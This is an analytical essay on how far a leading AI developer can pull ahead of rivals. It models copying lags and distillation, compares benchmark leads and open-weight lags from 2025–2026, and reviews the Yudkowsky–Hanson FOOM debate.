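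AI seems to have had both kinds of progress. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. At the start of each era, one laboratory jumped ahead with a new method, then the others worked out the method and caught up. Shared standards made catching up easier, because a trick that improves one transformer model will often improve another.

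Developers also depend on each other for inputs. Google competes with Anthropic but also rents computers to it, so Google gains when Anthropic grows.

Cumulative advantage can widen a developer's lead. Suppose a developer whose model is 10% better earns 20% more than its rivals and spends the extra money on research. The lead grows with each round if this makes its next model 12% better than theirs, but shrinks if the next model is only 8% better.

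Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's factors and suggested others, and Hanson added many of them to his list. Results vary more when competitors have very different designs. Competitors who share values and expect gradual rewards are more likely to share information than those racing for one enormous prize. Yudkowsky thought this was why Engelbart was more willing to share the mouse with fellow scientists than rival AI projects would be to cooperate. He noted that other people focus on agreements to divide the proceeds, competitors that don't want to dominate, or winners that split into several different successors. He focused mostly on cumulative advantage and on recursivity, which he had also used to explain Engelbart's failure.

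Hanson gave the factors no weights, so we can't use his list to calculate how large a lead to expect.

### A leader and a follower

Suppose the leader's models gain $g$ points a year on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and a follower reaches each level $\tau$ years after the leader did. The leader is then ahead by

$$G = g\tau$$

If the leader gains 14 points a year and the copying lag is four months, the lead is about 4.7 points. At 28 points a year, it is about 9.3. By the earlier estimate, doubling a model's training compute adds 4.5 points, so the lead has grown from the equivalent of about twice the compute to about four times, even though the follower is still four months behind.

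This has already happened on a smaller scale. When progress on Epoch AI's index sped up in April 2024, a developer that stayed four months behind would have been almost twice as many points behind as before.

If the leader's speed doubles every year, a constant lag produces a lead that also doubles every year. (The table starts at 4.2 points instead of 4.7 because the leader was slower during the previous four months.)

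| Year | Leader's speed, points a year | Lead with a four-month lag | Lag that would keep the lead at 4.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 4.2 | 4 months |
| 1 | 28 | 8.3 | 1.9 months |
| 2 | 56 | 17 | 4 weeks |
| 3 | 112 | 33 | 2 weeks |

Followers may struggle to shorten the lag this much. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a company that immediately understood a rival's innovations would have to train a new model, which might take three months. If followers spend the fourth month of the lag working out what the leader did, and AI halves that time, the lag falls to three and a half months. A leader gaining 28 points a year would then still be 8.2 points ahead.

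A constant lag doesn't prove that anyone is copying. Two developers who learn nothing from each other but follow the same growth path also stay the same time apart. To separate the two sources of progress, suppose the follower gains $r$ points a year from its own research and closes the gap by copying at a rate $c$. The lead then changes by

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = g - r - cG$$

and settles at $(g-r)/c$. If $r$ is 7 and $c$ is 1.5 per year, a leader gaining 14 points a year stays 4.7 points ahead, because at that distance the follower copies another 7 points a year.

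| What changes | Eventual lead |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.7 points |
| Both developers' own research becomes twice as fast | 9.3 points |
| Only the leader's research becomes twice as fast | 14 points |
| Copying becomes half as effective | 9.3 points |
| Copying stops | Grows by 7 points a year without limit |

A leader can therefore double its lead without doing any better research, by becoming harder to copy.

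### How close developers have been

The leading AI developers have been very close to one another. The table compares each new top model with the best model from any other developer at the time, using scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026.

| Release | New top model | Developer | Score | Lead over other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 2.6 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 | 3.5 |
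| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | 0.6 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 | 0.7 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 | 2.7 |

The lead changed hands four times in less than four months. Anthropic narrowly missed taking it in February, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day that OpenAI released a model that scored 0.6 points higher. At 14 points a year, the largest of these leads equals about three months of progress and the smallest about two weeks. The index is too imprecise to rank such close competitors reliably. In Epoch's table, the uncertainty range for the top model in March runs from 155 to 165, and the range for Google's best model is almost the same.

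Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are further behind. Epoch AI put their average lag at three months, or 7 points, in October 2025, and at four months, or 8 points, in May 2026. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven months for cyber tasks (October 2026).

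These numbers don't fit a steady 14 points a year, at which four months would be worth only 4.7 points. Part of the difference may come from how people measure lags when models improve in jumps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one. Suppose a leader releases a model that scores 150 in January and one that scores 158 in July, and a follower releases one that scores 151 in August. By this rule the follower is one month behind, although its model scores 7 points below the July model and the leader took about five months, on average, to gain 7 points.

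Lags are also backward-looking, since they measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01 contrasts this with how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. If the leader is 8 points ahead and has been gaining 24 points a year, the lag is four months. If the follower gains only 12 points a year, it will take eight months to reach the leader's present level.

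Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has made the most detailed comparison of their cyber skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the open models' lag at four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

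AISI warns that this result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at attacking software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

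Public tests may also understate how far followers lag. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers can't prepare for. But it adds that private testers often run open models through outside companies, which may run them badly and make the gap look too large.

None of these comparisons covers models that a developer keeps to itself, such as the internal model mentioned in METR's review of Anthropic. If the leader uses its best model internally for three months before release and its rivals release theirs immediately, a comparison of public models understates its lead by three months.

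### How rivals copy

Methods spread between AI developers as researchers gossip, change jobs and reconstruct each other's work from published information. Knowing that something is possible can also encourage rivals to put more effort into it. Epoch AI mentions that a small academic team nearly reproduced the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors followed within months, some using several times less computing power. By contrast, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*.

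Rivals can also train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. This takes surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to smaller models. The Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google has complained that somebody prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to find out how it worked.

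Models trained on another model's answers, a method called distillation, are usually worse than the original, and they retain some skills better than others. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on a mathematics test and 72% on a test of difficult science questions. The smallest model trained on its answers scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be one reason Kimi K3 did poorly at cyber attacks.

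Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation lets a company get close to the leaders with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the maker of GLM) combined. Copying also helps the leaders, who read open research and can outbid poorer companies for staff. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices in China. A follower can't take the lead by copying alone, because it has to discover something the leader doesn't know.

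A leader could make distillation much harder by withholding its best models or releasing them only to selected customers. It would then lose sales, and its staff could still take what they know to a rival.

### Whose predictions did better

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews the two men's 2008–2013 debate and considers whose readers would have been less surprised by what happened next.

| Prediction | Who did better |
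|---|---|
| Whether Cyc, a huge database of facts that people entered by hand, was a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky |
| Whether AI would arrive before computer copies of human brains | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Whether AI systems could easily exchange what they had learned | Hanson |
| Whether one project's improvements would help others | Hanson |
| Whether algorithms mattered much more than computing power | Hanson |
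| Whether AI would need the knowledge people had accumulated | Unclear |
| Whether simple designs would handle many kinds of task | Unclear, because neither made a definite prediction |

The overall verdict is that Hanson "probably does a little better", with some possible weightings making it a draw.

Hanson's views have held up best on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. But the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, while one estimate of the gain from better algorithms in those years is 44-fold. Hanson had also expected AI designs to become more alike, as car designs did, which would make improvements easier to share.

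In Yudkowsky's favour, AI became far more general than Hanson expected. Hanson thought programs would be able to use Cyc's carefully organised facts well before they could use ordinary human writing, but today's models learned from ordinary writing and don't need Cyc. Yudkowsky also cites AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 became better than any human at Go without studying human games. Hanson replied that he had always accepted that narrow programs could progress quickly without human knowledge. General models do depend on enormous amounts of human knowledge.

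Readers disagree about how easily AI systems can exchange knowledge. Some point out that developers mostly train each new model from scratch, and that merging two networks directly works only if they shared the early part of their training. Others reply that distillation already transfers skills between models. Both sides have a point, because trained networks are hard to combine but people can easily reuse one another's methods.

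Shared methods and the need for expensive computers matter more than Cyc does to how far one developer can pull ahead, and both favour Hanson so far. But a reviewer on the *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* page argues that a prediction may have been more like astrology than forecasting if people still disagree about whether it came true. The scores are also provisional because Yudkowsky and Hanson were mainly arguing about a stage of AI development that hadn't yet arrived.

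### Close competition and self-sustaining acceleration

Developers have stayed this close during a period when, Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the feedback from AI to AI research was too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself. Once that feedback is strong enough, the same lag could have very different effects. Suppose the efficiency of the leader's algorithms is growing at a rate that would triple it in a year, and then accelerates according to the basic growth equation. Suppose also that a follower takes the same path four months later.

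| Time | Leader's advantage, power of 1.1 | Leader's advantage, power of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 18 months | 1.5 times | 4.2 times |
| 21 months | 1.6 times | 33 times |

With a power of 1.1, progress accelerates by itself but the lead hardly changes in 21 months, so rivals have plenty of time to hire, buy and copy. With a power of 1.5, most of the lead appears in the last three months, and there is little sign of it in the first year.

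Close competition makes a single winner less likely, because the runner-up begins the same acceleration soon after the leader. If the follower in the second case is two weeks behind instead of four months, the leader is only 2.4 times ahead after 21 months. This holds only if the runner-up can make the same progress itself. A follower that relies on distillation would fall much further behind if the leader stopped selling access to its models.

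The leading developer could isolate itself and keep its own feedback above one only if it no longer needed customers' money or rivals' discoveries.
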